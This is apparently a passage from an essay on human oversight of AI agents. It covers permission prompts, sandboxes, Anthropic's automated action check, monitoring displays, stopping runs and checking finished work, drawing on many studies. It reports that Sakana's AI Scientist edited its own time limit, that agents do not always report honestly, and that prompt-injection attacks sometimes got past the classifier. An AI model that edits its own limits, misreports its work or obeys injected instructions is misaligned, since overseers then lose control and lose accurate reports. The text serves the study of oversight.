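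An allow-list names actions the assistant may take without an approval prompt. Other standing rules can forbid an action or require a prompt every time. Lists of permitted commands have the same weakness as the prompts they replace, because they match the text of a command and not its effect. A rule about consequences, such as "never spend money", avoids that problem if the software can classify actions correctly.

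*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested such rules with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or refused each action. For a second group, a model let eight harmless actions through and left the other ten for the person to decide. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

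The people who wrote rules stopped about 40 percent of the unrequested actions, compared with 60 percent for those who answered every prompt and 54 percent for the group with the model. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day, and they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. Every private-data action in the simulation was unrequested, so "never" would have blocked them all without blocking anything they had requested, yet only 10 of 35 people chose it. They couldn't have known that in advance, and keeping the decision open must have seemed prudent. The rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to about 11 but didn't reliably save time once Yan included the time spent setting them. People in all three groups felt highly in control.

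A sandbox is a closed environment that limits which files and network connections an agent can reach, whatever command it runs, so its protection depends less on anyone interpreting the command correctly. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring. Zhong and colleagues traced 41 of their reports partly to sandboxes that were poorly suited to the work. Some blocked legitimate tasks, which led users to switch them off, and none protects the files inside. A sandbox around Ruth's receipts folder would keep the agent away from her other documents, but the agent could still delete the receipts, and Ruth would have to let it connect to the company portal.

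She could also switch the prompts off. The agent then works without interruption, but only its own judgement keeps it from damaging her files by mistake.

The remaining option is an automated action check, a separate model that allows or blocks the agent's actions in place of the prompt. Anthropic launched one for Claude Code in March 2026, called auto mode. According to Wu and colleagues, the agent can read and edit files within the project directly, while commands go to a classifier that reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. The classifier checks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. When it blocks one, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the ordinary prompts return. In an example Anthropic gives from its own offices, someone asked Claude to set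 up read-only access to billing. Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control, and the check blocked it.

### The 1,053-tester study

To compare the check with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the prompt.

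The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6 percent), while the automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0 percent). Testers refused about 17 percent of the time when the dangerous prompt came early in a session, but about 5 percent of the time when it came after 50 or more other prompts. The check's block rate stayed the same throughout the session.

Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed 6 that testers refused. The remaining numbers can be calculated by subtraction.

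| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the check's approval and the person's would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 percent. Adding the person therefore raises the catch rate by about half a percentage point, but requires them to answer every prompt. People refused 13.6 percent of all the commands. If their refusals had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the check missed, but they caught 6. The commands that got past the check seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

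The study has serious limits as a guide to real use. Anthropic sells the product and designed the comparison. The testers had none of their own files or work at stake, and an owner might read more carefully, although people who know they are being evaluated also have a reason to be careful. If owners caught half the commands the check missed, the combined rate would rise to about 94.5 percent, so the small benefit of adding a person depends on these particular testers. The decline over a session is also hard to interpret, because each tester met only one dangerous command. The comparison is therefore between different people, and those who click through quickly may be more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt.

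Anthropic's article doesn't report how many harmless commands the check blocked in the same sessions, and a check that blocked everything would score 100 percent but be useless. The study also covers only commands whose text shows they are dangerous. It mainly measures whether people read the prompt, which favors a classifier that reads every prompt with equal attention. It provides little evidence about dangerous scripts with harmless-sounding names.

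People caught a much higher share of bad requests in other experiments. Yan's participants blocked 60 percent of the unrequested actions when they had to approve everything, and Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused 45 percent of the unsafe requests even with the simplest prompt. But participants should have refused half of the requests in one of these studies and more than a third in the other. Each person saw fewer than twenty requests, and judging them was the whole task. Anthropic's testers were trying to get coding work done and saw one bad request among many ordinary ones. Ruth's situation is closer to theirs, and Bainbridge's monitors also lost their attention under such conditions.

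Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode, a model graded the sessions, and the percentages cover only flagged sessions. Differences in the work or in the flagging could therefore account for part of the gap.

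### What a question is worth to an inattentive reader

Horvitz's rule for when an agent should ask assumed that the answer would be reliable. The calculation for Ruth's suspected duplicate receipt changes a good deal if she answers like the average tester. The costs, invented for illustration, are the same as before: B = 5 minutes gained, L = 60 lost and c = 1 for a question. The probability that she wants the deletion is again p, and h is the share of unwanted deletions that she refuses when asked. If she approves all the deletions she does want, asking is worth

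pB − (1 − p)(1 − h)L − c.

With h = 1 this is the original formula. With h = 0.136, the expected values in minutes are:

| Probability that she wants the deletion | Act | Ask, if she always answers correctly | Ask, if she catches 13.6% | Do nothing | Best choice for the inattentive reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −27.5 | 1.5 | −24.4 | 0 | Do nothing |
| 0.90 | −1.5 | 3.5 | −1.7 | 0 | Do nothing |
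| 0.95 | 1.75 | 3.75 | 1.2 | 0 | Act |
| 0.99 | 4.35 | 3.95 | 3.4 | 0 | Act |

Asking now beats acting only when p is below about 0.88, and beats doing nothing only when p is above about 0.93, so it is never the best choice. An agent that used to ask across most of the range should now delete the file if it is at least about 92 percent sure, and otherwise leave it alone.

In general, asking can be the best choice for some value of p only if

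h > c/B + c/L,

which here means a reader who catches at least 22 percent. The testers fell short of that even early in their sessions. A larger loss hardly helps, because however large L becomes, h still has to exceed c/B, or 20 percent. When a mistake would be very expensive and the reader is unreliable, the agent does better to leave the action undone than to ask about it. Cheaper questions help more. If Ruth answers ten at once in three minutes, c falls to 0.3 and the required catch rate to 6.5 percent, assuming she reads a list as well as she reads a single prompt.

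The 13.6 percent figure comes from dangerous commands in a coding study, and Ruth may well do better with a question about her own receipts, especially if the agent shows her both files. A prompt is therefore worth interrupting someone for only when there is reason to think they will read it and can understand it.

### Doubts about the automated check

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about Anthropic's article, the software developer Willison (2026) accepts that constant prompts don't keep people safe and that the check is an improvement. But he points out that it still let 11 percent of the dangerous commands through, and asks for more independent confirmation. He worries more about prompt injection, in which somebody plants instructions in material that the agent reads. He would rather give an agent no access to data or tools that could do harm if triggered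 wrongly.

Anthropic commissioned outside tests. Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt-injection attempts against three Claude models running in auto mode, and none succeeded. The same attacks succeeded 5.83 percent of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with automated review. The Claude result is limited evidence that auto mode's check works, because the attacks succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time against recent Claude models with no check at all. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for safety, attacked the classifier more directly. The classifier missed 12 percent of Apollo's synthetic attacks at first and 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened it.

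Attackers can defeat such checks, and ordinary ambiguity also makes them less reliable. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a deliberately difficult test, an earlier version let through 81 percent of the actions that exceeded the user's authorisation.

Wu and colleagues' results suggest that checks benefit more from better evidence than from stricter rules. They built pairs of tasks with identical requests and commands, but the command ran a harmful program in one task and a harmless program in the other. With no approval step, 71.6 percent of the harmful tasks ended in damage, compared with 62.7 percent with auto mode. Their own system first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, then gives another model a short report of what changed. If that model objects, the system restores the earlier state. This reduced the damage to 7.8 percent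 and blocked only 1 percent of the harmless tasks. Without the report, the same approving model blocked 61.8 percent of the harmless tasks because it couldn't distinguish them from the harmful ones. The agent and the classifier in these tests used models from other companies, so the auto mode figure doesn't describe the product as Anthropic ships it. The system also can't undo anything that has left the computer, so it cuts off the network during the trial run.

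Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, raise a different objection, that users have little say in what an automated check allows. They examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that people often had to choose between frequent prompts and review by a model whose decisions they could barely see or adjust. Codex at least made its review an explicit setting, off by default. In the Claude chatbot, an action marked "Needs approval" sometimes went ahead because a model had inferred permission from the conversation, and the chatbot didn't tell the user, who would believe they were still making the decisions.

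Anthropic says that the check does not eliminate risk, and recommends that people still review Claude's actions for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that a business runs on. Someone examining one important change is in a different position from someone answering the fiftieth prompt of the afternoon, so this recommendation does not necessarily conflict with a study in which people caught 13.6 percent of dangers.

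Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it is the starting mode on every plan from release 2.1.283. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. The company notes that its data are specific to Claude Code. The default is therefore spreading from programmers, whose commands the study tested, to people like Ruth, whose agent's worst mistake might be a wrong claim rather than a dangerous command.

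### Which actions still deserve a human decision

The most important properties of an action are how much harm a mistake would do and whether anybody could undo it. Zhong and colleagues found that 40 percent of the harms with known outcomes in their reports were unrecoverable. People tend to publicise disasters, so the share in ordinary use is probably lower. Zhong and colleagues propose letting agents make changes that the system can reverse, holding those changes for the user to review together, and stopping the agent beforehand only when reversal is impossible. Under this scheme, an agent could delete a file that has a saved copy, but it would be stopped before sending a password to a stranger.

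Practitioners set roughly the same limits themselves. Almost all of Salerno and colleagues' respondents were comfortable giving an agent read-only access, and more than 80 percent were more willing to grant access if it was clearly limited or confined to an isolated environment. But 61.7 percent would never give an agent sensitive data, and 56.1 percent would never give it full control of the machine. Only 23.4 percent ruled out deletion entirely, perhaps because many respondents keep backups.

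For Ruth's claim, the sorting might look like this:

| | Easy to undo | Hard or impossible to undo |
|---|---|---|
| A mistake does little harm | Entering a purchase in the draft. The agent should go ahead without asking. | Emailing a hotel for a copy of a bill. A standing rule or an automated check is enough. |
| A mistake does serious harm | Recalculating every amount, with the old version saved. The agent should go ahead, and Ruth should review the changes together. | Submitting the claim, deleting the only copy of a receipt or sharing bank details. Ruth should decide. |

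For reversible actions that still make people uneasy, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel. The user can also undo the action afterwards. Ruth doesn't have to respond to the countdown, and if she misses a mistake, it does little harm because she can undo it. This design would be a poor choice for submitting the claim, because her silence would count as consent to something she can't take back.

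The stakes depend on the situation as well as the type of action. Reading a file is usually harmless, but reading one that contains passwords may not be, and a payment of 5 euros needs less thought than one of 5,000. Several small actions can also add up to a large one, as they did in the auditor's report. Sorting actions by their stakes therefore has to take into account what the agent has already done. This is a reason to have a human decide at the end of a chain of steps, just before the results leave the user's control.

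Ruth would then face two or three prompts in the whole job, and could spend half a minute or more on each. Their wording matters a great deal. She would learn almost nothing from "Click the Submit button?" A more useful prompt would be "Submit a claim for 9,800 euros? You expected about 4,000, and you can't change the claim afterwards", because it shows her the figure that made her stop when she did the work by hand.

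## Watching a running agent and stepping in

Ruth's agent works without her between permission prompts. Suppose it needs 40 minutes to read the 140 receipts and draft the claim. If it enters 6,700 kroner as 6,700 euros, no prompt will appear, because typing a number into a draft is harmless and easy to undo. Ruth can catch the mistake before the agent finishes, but only if she looks at what it is doing and recognises the problem.

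### What a person can see

Agent products offer several views of a run. For Ruth's claim they might look like this:

| Display | What Ruth might see | What she could still miss | Time it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress notice | "Reading receipt 43 of 140" | Whether the first 42 are right | A glance |
| Reasoning summary | "Converting the hotel bills to euros" | Anything the agent leaves out or describes wrongly | A few minutes |
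| Activity log | Every file opened and every value entered, including the 6,700 | Which of several hundred entries matters | Half an hour or more |
| Screen view | The portal's form filling up | Anything the agent does outside that window | The whole run |

The activity log is the most complete of these and the hardest to use. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes a test of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. Researchers asked it a quiz question about which two American cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer, and the log ran to 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

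A reasoning summary is shorter, but the agent writes it, and Passi and Singh warn that models' explanations of their steps are often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. They also think designers tend to display whatever the system can easily produce. A scrolling list of tool calls is easy to produce, but it won't help a user notice that the agent has just kept false information.

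### Whether displays help people find errors

Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tried to make a run easier to follow in *WaitGPT*. They first interviewed eight people who used ChatGPT to analyse data. While it worked, ChatGPT hid its code by default and showed only a percentage. Seven of the eight rarely opened the code during the wait and turned to side tasks or personal matters. One said that reading code was exhausting, "so I'd rather leave it alone".

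WaitGPT draws a diagram of the analysis as the model writes the code. Each table and each operation, such as filtering or sorting, gets its own symbol, and the user can open a symbol to see the data at that point. Twelve postgraduates used the diagram for half of ten tasks and ordinary commented code for the other half. The researchers had fixed the model's first answer to each task, and six of the ten answers contained an error. Participants had to decide whether the code was correct. Six people judged each task with each display, and the results for the different types of error add up as follows:

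| What was wrong with the code | Correct judgements with the diagram | Correct judgements with code only |
|---|---|---|
| Something was missing (4 tasks) | 14 of 24 | 14 of 24 |
| An operation was wrong (2 tasks) | 10 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Nothing (4 tasks) | 24 of 24 | 23 of 24 |

The diagram made no overall difference when the model had left something out, such as a step to remove duplicates. In one task, participants asked for the ten employees with the highest current salaries, and the model didn't exclude people on leave. The diagram shows only the steps that the model took, so a missing step doesn't appear in it. The diagram's whole advantage for wrong operations came from one task, in which the model had sorted numbers as text. Participants could open the table and see that the order was wrong.

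These numbers are too small to prove much, but the participants' confidence rose more clearly than their accuracy. Ten of the twelve said the diagram made them more confident that the result was correct. They also found the work much less demanding with the diagram than with the code.

*Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* tests two designs that let people intervene at several points. One breaks the problem into small steps and lets the user edit the assumptions and code at each step. The other divides the problem into three editable phases: assumptions, plan and code. Eighteen participants reported more control with both designs than with an ordinary chat, and said the work was easier to verify and correct. As in the WaitGPT study, these reports can't show how many errors people would catch.

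More detail can even do harm. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fernandes and colleagues found that wordy reasoning traces can lower users' performance and leave them with a poor idea of how well they are doing. A reader of such a trace may feel well informed but have less attention left for the result.

### Waits that are too short to use

Watching an agent is also hard because people don't know how long a run will last. Pu and colleagues interviewed 12 people at a large technology company, nearly all of whom used agents several times a day. One said a task might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour". Ten often watched the agent to catch mistakes, and one had stopped a run after seeing the agent look in the wrong folder. But they mostly found the traces unreadable and felt they were wasting time. Those who switched to something else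 often stayed away longer than they intended, and then had to work out what the agent had been doing.

The researchers call these intervals micro-waits and built Sidecar for them, a second chat beside the main one with access to the conversation, the agent's reasoning and the unfinished work. Sidecar lists decisions the agent has made without instructions, along with ideas the user may want to explore. The user can ask it questions or draft the next request there. Sidecar can't change the work itself, so users can think aloud without triggering an unwanted action.

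Sixteen people each did two tasks, one with Sidecar and one without. Half built small web applications and the others made short videos. The median wait was 72 seconds with Sidecar and 76 seconds without.

| Measure | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Waits in which people left the agent's tab | 26 of 56 | 7 of 63 |
| Share of waiting time on other tabs | 35% | 13% |
| Feeling that attention was fragmented (median, out of 7) | 6 | 3 |
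| Feeling of involvement in the agent's work (median, out of 7) | 3.5 | 5 |
| Mental demand (median, out of 7) | 2.5 | 5 |

Six participants discovered a decision they did not want while the agent was still running. One of them realised which game the agent was building and intervened. Without Sidecar, the same person had understood what the agent was doing only when they saw the finished screen. Others learned what they had left out of their requests. For Ruth, such a list might reveal which exchange rate the agent chose, but probably not the misread kroner.

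The mental demand on participants doubled, partly because they had to work out how each suggestion related to what the agent was doing. Suggestions for more than one step ahead were especially tiring. Many participants also watched Sidecar instead of the code, so they were relying on a second model's interpretation of the first model's work.

Pu and colleagues measured attention, opinions and behaviour, but not the quality of the finished videos and applications. Participants also worked on assigned tasks, and five said the system's novelty made it more engaging. It is therefore unclear whether staying on the page is worth the effort, particularly for a wait of just over a minute. The researchers accept that doing nothing is reasonable during some waits.

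### Looking for a telling sign

Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on its own routine analyses. The scientists set a task, let the agent run and then examine the results and logs, without watching it continuously. Their methods still suggest what would be worth watching for during a run.

In one task, the agent had to label when a walking fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, checked a simple graph of the left and right front legs. A walking fly moves these legs alternately, so one line should rise as the other falls. If the lines don't alternate, something has already gone wrong and the later steps aren't worth reading. Ryo also preferred a visible cut-off for the leg's speed because he could see on the same graph whether the labels followed it.

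A cue like this graph helps people catch only the errors that someone has anticipated and made visible. For example, Python counts from zero and MATLAB, another programming language, counts from one, so an agent that passes data between them carelessly can shift every label by one video frame while the graph still looks plausible.

Passi and Singh conclude that displays should highlight the few facts a person can act on, rather than everything the system records. Ruth could ask her agent for a running total after every 20 receipts, with a separate line for any purchase above 1,000 euros. She would see the Copenhagen hotel within seconds of opening the list. This only works because she knows roughly what her purchases cost, and someone unfamiliar with the receipts might accept the hotel line.

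A check on results can miss a faulty method, as happened in another of the laboratory's tasks. The agent had to compare how fast a group of flies moved with a light on and off, by averaging each fly's speed and then averaging across the flies. Instead, it used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer fell within the permitted range. The scientists discovered this shortcut, which Ryo called "numerically right but methodologically wrong", only when they audited the procedure.

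Members of the laboratory also argued about how much to tell the agent before it started, which Passi and Singh call steering. A sparse prompt exposed the agent's assumptions, but a detailed one could supply so much of the method that the task no longer tested the agent. In one small trial, the agent did slightly worse with the sparse prompt but used fewer tokens. Someone who only wants the job done has less reason to worry about making the task too easy.

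These cases come from one laboratory with unusually clear standards for a valid method. They are good evidence that a result can look sound even when the procedure behind it was bad, but they can't show how often this happens in office work. They also support Passi and Singh's claim that intervention depends on knowledge, observation and control. Passi and Singh argue that product designers often provide a pause button but neglect knowledge and observation.

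### How watching changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) studied how people use agents, including Claude Code. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent work without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns, compared with about 5 percent for new users.

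Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users still oversee the agent but watch for trouble instead of checking every step. Users who approve every action have little need to interrupt, because they can refuse at the next prompt, while those who have switched the prompts off have to step in while the agent is working.

The figures fit that explanation but also others. People who reach 750 sessions probably differ from those who gave up after ten, and they may attempt harder work. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* notes that experienced users interrupt more often during complex tasks. Anthropic adds that manual approval was still the default, so some of the rise in automatic approval may reflect people finding the setting. Users may also interrupt an agent because they have changed their minds, rather than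 to correct it.

The interruption rate doesn't show how many interruptions the work needed. If 9 turns in 100 go wrong and people interrupt 9 others, the rate is the same as if they had interrupted exactly the 9 that went wrong. Measuring the skill of experienced users would require planting errors in the runs they watch, as Anthropic later did with its permission prompts.

Anthropic also concluded that people give models less latitude than the models can handle. That may be true when judged by the difficulty of the tasks models can finish. But Ruth watches partly because of what an error would do and whether she would notice it later, and she can't determine either from a model's success rate on hard tasks.

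### Supervising several agents

People who find watching one agent tedious can start another. Robotics researchers have a simple estimate, called fan-out, of how many machines one person can supervise. If N is how long each machine can run unattended and A is how much attention it then needs, the estimate is

N/A + 1.

Suppose each of Ruth's agents works for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of her time. While one runs, she can attend to four others, so she can supervise 20/5 + 1 = 5 agents. If each needs 15 minutes, the formula gives 2.3, so she can supervise only two.

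Attention time includes the time spent remembering what each agent was doing. If that takes Ruth 3 minutes at every switch, A rises from 5 to 8 minutes and the estimate falls from 5 to 3.5 agents. A display that helps her remember faster could let her supervise more agents, even if it never helped her find an error.

The formula also assumes that agents need help one at a time, at regular intervals. Suppose the running and attention times vary randomly around averages of 20 and 5 minutes. In a standard queueing model with exponentially distributed times, an agent in a group of five waits about 6 minutes on average before Ruth gets to it. With three agents, the average wait is a little over 2 minutes. The wait is only a nuisance if the agent has paused, but if it has gone wrong and is still running, the error can spread before she steps in.

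Anthropic's own employees supervise agents on a much larger scale. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 interactive agents worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. According to Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026), this figure counts only agents that employees direct, not those that run entirely on their own. A Korean summary of the study, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), gives a ratio of 19 to 1 for the research organisation.

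If one person divided all their working hours equally among six agents, each agent would run unattended for five times as long as it was supervised. With 19 agents, it would be 18 times as long. These comparisons are rough, because agents can also work at night and people do other things besides supervising them.

Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week just to read everything their agents produce. Employees therefore spend more time on what the study calls "meta-work", such as building tools that make the agents' activity visible. A Korean summary of the study reports that the share of their work spent managing agents rose from 10 to 22 percent.

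Agents also spend much of their time idle. According to the same summary, about 80 percent of the time in interactive sessions was spent waiting for a person. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, instead attributes 80 percent of session delays to such waiting. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, supports the first, stronger claim, writing that the agents spend more time waiting for people than working.

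Each of Ruth's agents works for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of her attention. She would have to keep about 20 agents open before they spent 80 percent of their time waiting for her or receiving her attention, and only four would be working at any moment. The employees at Anthropic may have overloaded themselves like this, or they may just leave sessions open over lunch. Hochstein points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent does no damage, and trying to eliminate its waits could push people to answer too quickly.

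The main weakness of fan-out as a guide to oversight is that it doesn't measure how well a person oversees the agents. If Ruth cuts her attention from 5 minutes to 1, by the formula she can supervise 21 agents instead of 5, but she may miss nearly every error. The ratio of 6 to 1 has the same weakness, because it measures only how much agents work.

Some evidence about quality is reassuring. The Korean summary describes a comparison of 192 engineers who adopted agents with 74 who didn't. Output rose considerably, and people deleted or reversed code written by agents no more often than code written by colleagues. But the engineers chose whether to adopt agents, and people reverse only the errors they find. If the amount of code grows faster than the time available to read it, people may find a smaller share of the errors.

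### When to stop and how to redirect

Ruth doesn't need to be sure that something is wrong before she stops a run. If q is the probability of a real problem, R the time she would save by catching it now, and s the time it takes to stop, look and restart, then stopping is worthwhile when

q × R > s.

Suppose Ruth sees the 6,700 and suspects that the agent is ignoring currencies. Correcting every foreign receipt after the run would take 30 minutes, and stopping to look would take 2. She should stop if the chance of a problem is above 2/30, or about 7 percent. But if the stop also discards 20 minutes of good work that the agent has to redo, s rises to 22, and she should wait until she is 73 percent sure. People can act on much weaker suspicions when stopping keeps the finished work.

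The time Ruth would save by stopping the agent usually shrinks as the run goes on, because less work is left. At the 139th receipt, she may as well let it finish the draft and then correct it. But if the agent is about to do something she can't undo, such as submitting the claim, even a slight doubt justifies stopping it, however much of the job is done.

Some products already let users interrupt an agent without losing its work. Dust's *Steering conversations*, a guide to the company's agent software, says that a stopped agent keeps everything it has done, and that users can also send a message while the agent is working. In the guide's example, someone asks for a bar chart while the agent is halfway through building a dashboard, and the agent adjusts without starting again. This is the seller's description, and it includes no measurements of how reliably agents follow such messages.

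WaitGPT allows more precise changes because it saves the state of the data for each piece of code. A user can change one operation in the diagram and rerun the analysis without having the model rewrite everything. Eight of the twelve participants liked working on individual steps, and one preferred to edit the code directly because a new chat might introduce new errors. Ruth has no diagram, but she can limit a correction in words: "Keep the rows you've finished. Check the currency on every receipt, including those, and show me the changes before you continue."

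Some messages to an agent aren't worth interrupting it for. One of Pu and colleagues' participants had things to tell the agent but held them back, "because then I interrupt it". Sidecar let people prepare such messages and send them when the agent finished. An agent's interface should make clear whether a message will be queued or change the current work, because a user who confuses the two may disrupt a good run or let a bad one continue.

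### Why a stop may fail

Users may stop an agent too late. Passi and Singh observe that a pause button is useless unless the user can tell what the agent has done and when to press it. Early errors are the hardest to catch in time, because the agent builds later steps on them while everything still looks orderly.

It can also fail because the word "stop" typed into the chat goes to the model, which has to receive it, understand it and comply. A stop button that works through the harness can prevent the next action whatever the model would have done. If the harness delivers messages only between actions, a long action will finish before the model receives the instruction. The model may also interpret the instruction more narrowly than Ruth meant, for example by no longer entering receipts but still tidying the folder.

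A limit set in advance can work when nobody is watching, but an agent may be able to change it. Passi and Singh describe a 2024 test by the company Sakana AI of its AI Scientist, a system for automating research. The team had limited how long each experiment could run. When experiments exceeded the limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend it instead of making the experiments faster. A longer limit was one way to finish the experiment, so the case doesn't imply that the system wanted to escape control. A time limit therefore belongs in software that the agent has no permission to edit.

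Finally, even a stop that works perfectly doesn't undo what the agent has already done. It won't recall an email or withdraw a submitted claim, and a program the agent has started may keep running. Stopping partway through a group of related changes can also leave things disorganized. If Ruth stops her agent while it is moving receipts into new folders, some will be in the old place and some in the new, and she will need the log to tell which.

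Passi and Singh want organisations to decide beforehand who may halt an agent and who may revoke its credentials, the passwords and keys that give it access to other systems. Revoking credentials is a useful backup because it works even if the agent doesn't respond to a stop command. Ruth should find out before the run how to disconnect the agent from the portal and her folder. If it carries on after she presses stop, she can cut off its access and then work out what it has done.

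## Checking the finished work

Suppose Ruth's agent finishes without trouble and saves a draft claim for 4,190 euros. It has converted the Copenhagen hotel bill correctly, but a taxi receipt from the same trip shows only the number 240, which the agent has entered as 240 euros instead of 240 kroner (about 32 euros). The total is close to the 4,000 euros Ruth expected, so the comparison that exposed the hotel mistake now reassures her. An error that the available checks don't reveal is called a silent defect.

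### Why finished work is hard to judge

People who do a task by hand check it as they go. *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026) compares programmers working with and without AI. Those without it checked their code often and briefly, using small tests they made up as needed. Of the 16 who had the AI write the solution, 11 spent the checking stage reading the code, which they had to understand before they could judge whether it followed the approach they had in mind.

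Finished work also looks uniform, and in Ruth's draft the wrong row is laid out as neatly as the right ones. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested for such errors in 52 fields, from accounting to music notation. In the study, 19 models edited real documents and then reversed each edit, so a perfect model would have restored the original. After ten edits and ten reversals, three of the best models of spring 2026 had lost or corrupted an average of 25 percent of the content. Newer models have since replaced them, and the main test gave the models no tools, so the percentage is a poor guide to current agents. The kind of damage is still instructive, because the errors were sparse but severe, and a reader who sampled a few passages could easily have missed them.

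The agent may also have checked its own work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that some treated test results as a guarantee that the code was correct. If the agent wrote both the code and the tests, one misunderstanding can affect both. If an agent mistakes the 240 for euros, it will confirm that the row matches the receipt when Ruth asks it to check. This can happen even if the agent reports honestly, which agents don't always do.

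Sometimes the person lacks the knowledge to judge the result, and that may be why they delegated the task. Ruth at least remembers the taxi, but she would find it harder to check a tax return for a country whose rules she doesn't know.

People also leave much of their checking until the work is finished. In *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could reverse the changes or expected to inspect the result.

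*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 American adults in May 2025. About 75 percent of those who answered the question about checking said they checked AI output at least some of the time. Programmers' own accounts suggest that such checks often fail. Among the 116 respondents in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), 25 percent said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it, and 99.1 percent had at least once accepted code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. To find out where the checks fail, researchers have to plant errors and watch whether people catch them.

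### Thirty-six programmers and a faulty agent

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Pattie Maes, who had defended software agents in the 1997 debate with Shneiderman, is a co-author. Each participant did six short programming tasks, such as adding up what gym members owed. A coding agent wrote the first version, and the participant could read it, edit it, run it with their own examples or question the agent. Before handing the work in, participants had to get it through automatic checks whose contents they couldn't see. They were warned that these checks covered only basic functionality.

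The researchers controlled what the agent produced. Of the six tasks, two had correct code, two had code that passed the checks despite a silent defect, and two had code that failed the checks, with a comment explaining what was wrong. The order varied between participants, who saw the results of their first three tasks before starting the last three.

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight:

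- Perceived oversight is people's own assessment of how carefully and successfully they evaluated the agent's work. Participants rated their confidence and their thoroughness from 1 to 5 after each task.
- Behavioural oversight is what they observably did to get evidence beyond the agent's initial output, such as reading code, rereading the requirements or running extra tests.
- Effective oversight is whether they found and corrected the planted defect.

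A person can have the first two without the third. In this study they often did.

### Where the checks failed

Usable results exist for 71 of the 72 silent-defect cases. Participants resolved 28 of them, or 39 percent. Few of the others went wrong through plain neglect, because in 65 of the 71 cases participants did some checking beyond what the task required. In 40 cases they examined a risk connected with the task's requirements. In 35 their check produced evidence that exposed the defect, in 30 they recognised what it meant, and in 26 they went on to fix the code. They fixed two more defects without a targeted test. The cases ended as follows:

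| How the case ended | Cases | Defect resolved? |
|---|---|---|
| The participant relied on the required checks alone | 6 | No |
| The participant made only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 | No |
| The participant examined a plausible risk, but a different one | 5 | No |
| The participant produced evidence of the defect and didn't recognise it | 5 | No |
| The participant recognised the defect but didn't fix it properly | 4 | No |
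| The participant found and fixed it through a relevant test | 26 | Yes |
| The participant fixed it another way | 2 | Yes |

The hardest part for participants was thinking of the right thing to test. In 29 of the 43 failures, the participant never examined a relevant risk. When participants had revealing evidence in front of them, they recognised it 30 times out of 35.

The gym's billing task shows why. The code had to add up each member's approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The agent's version ignored refunds as well. With some invented amounts, three possible tests give these results:

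| Test | Correct balance | Balance from the faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| An approved charge of 60 | 60 | 60 |
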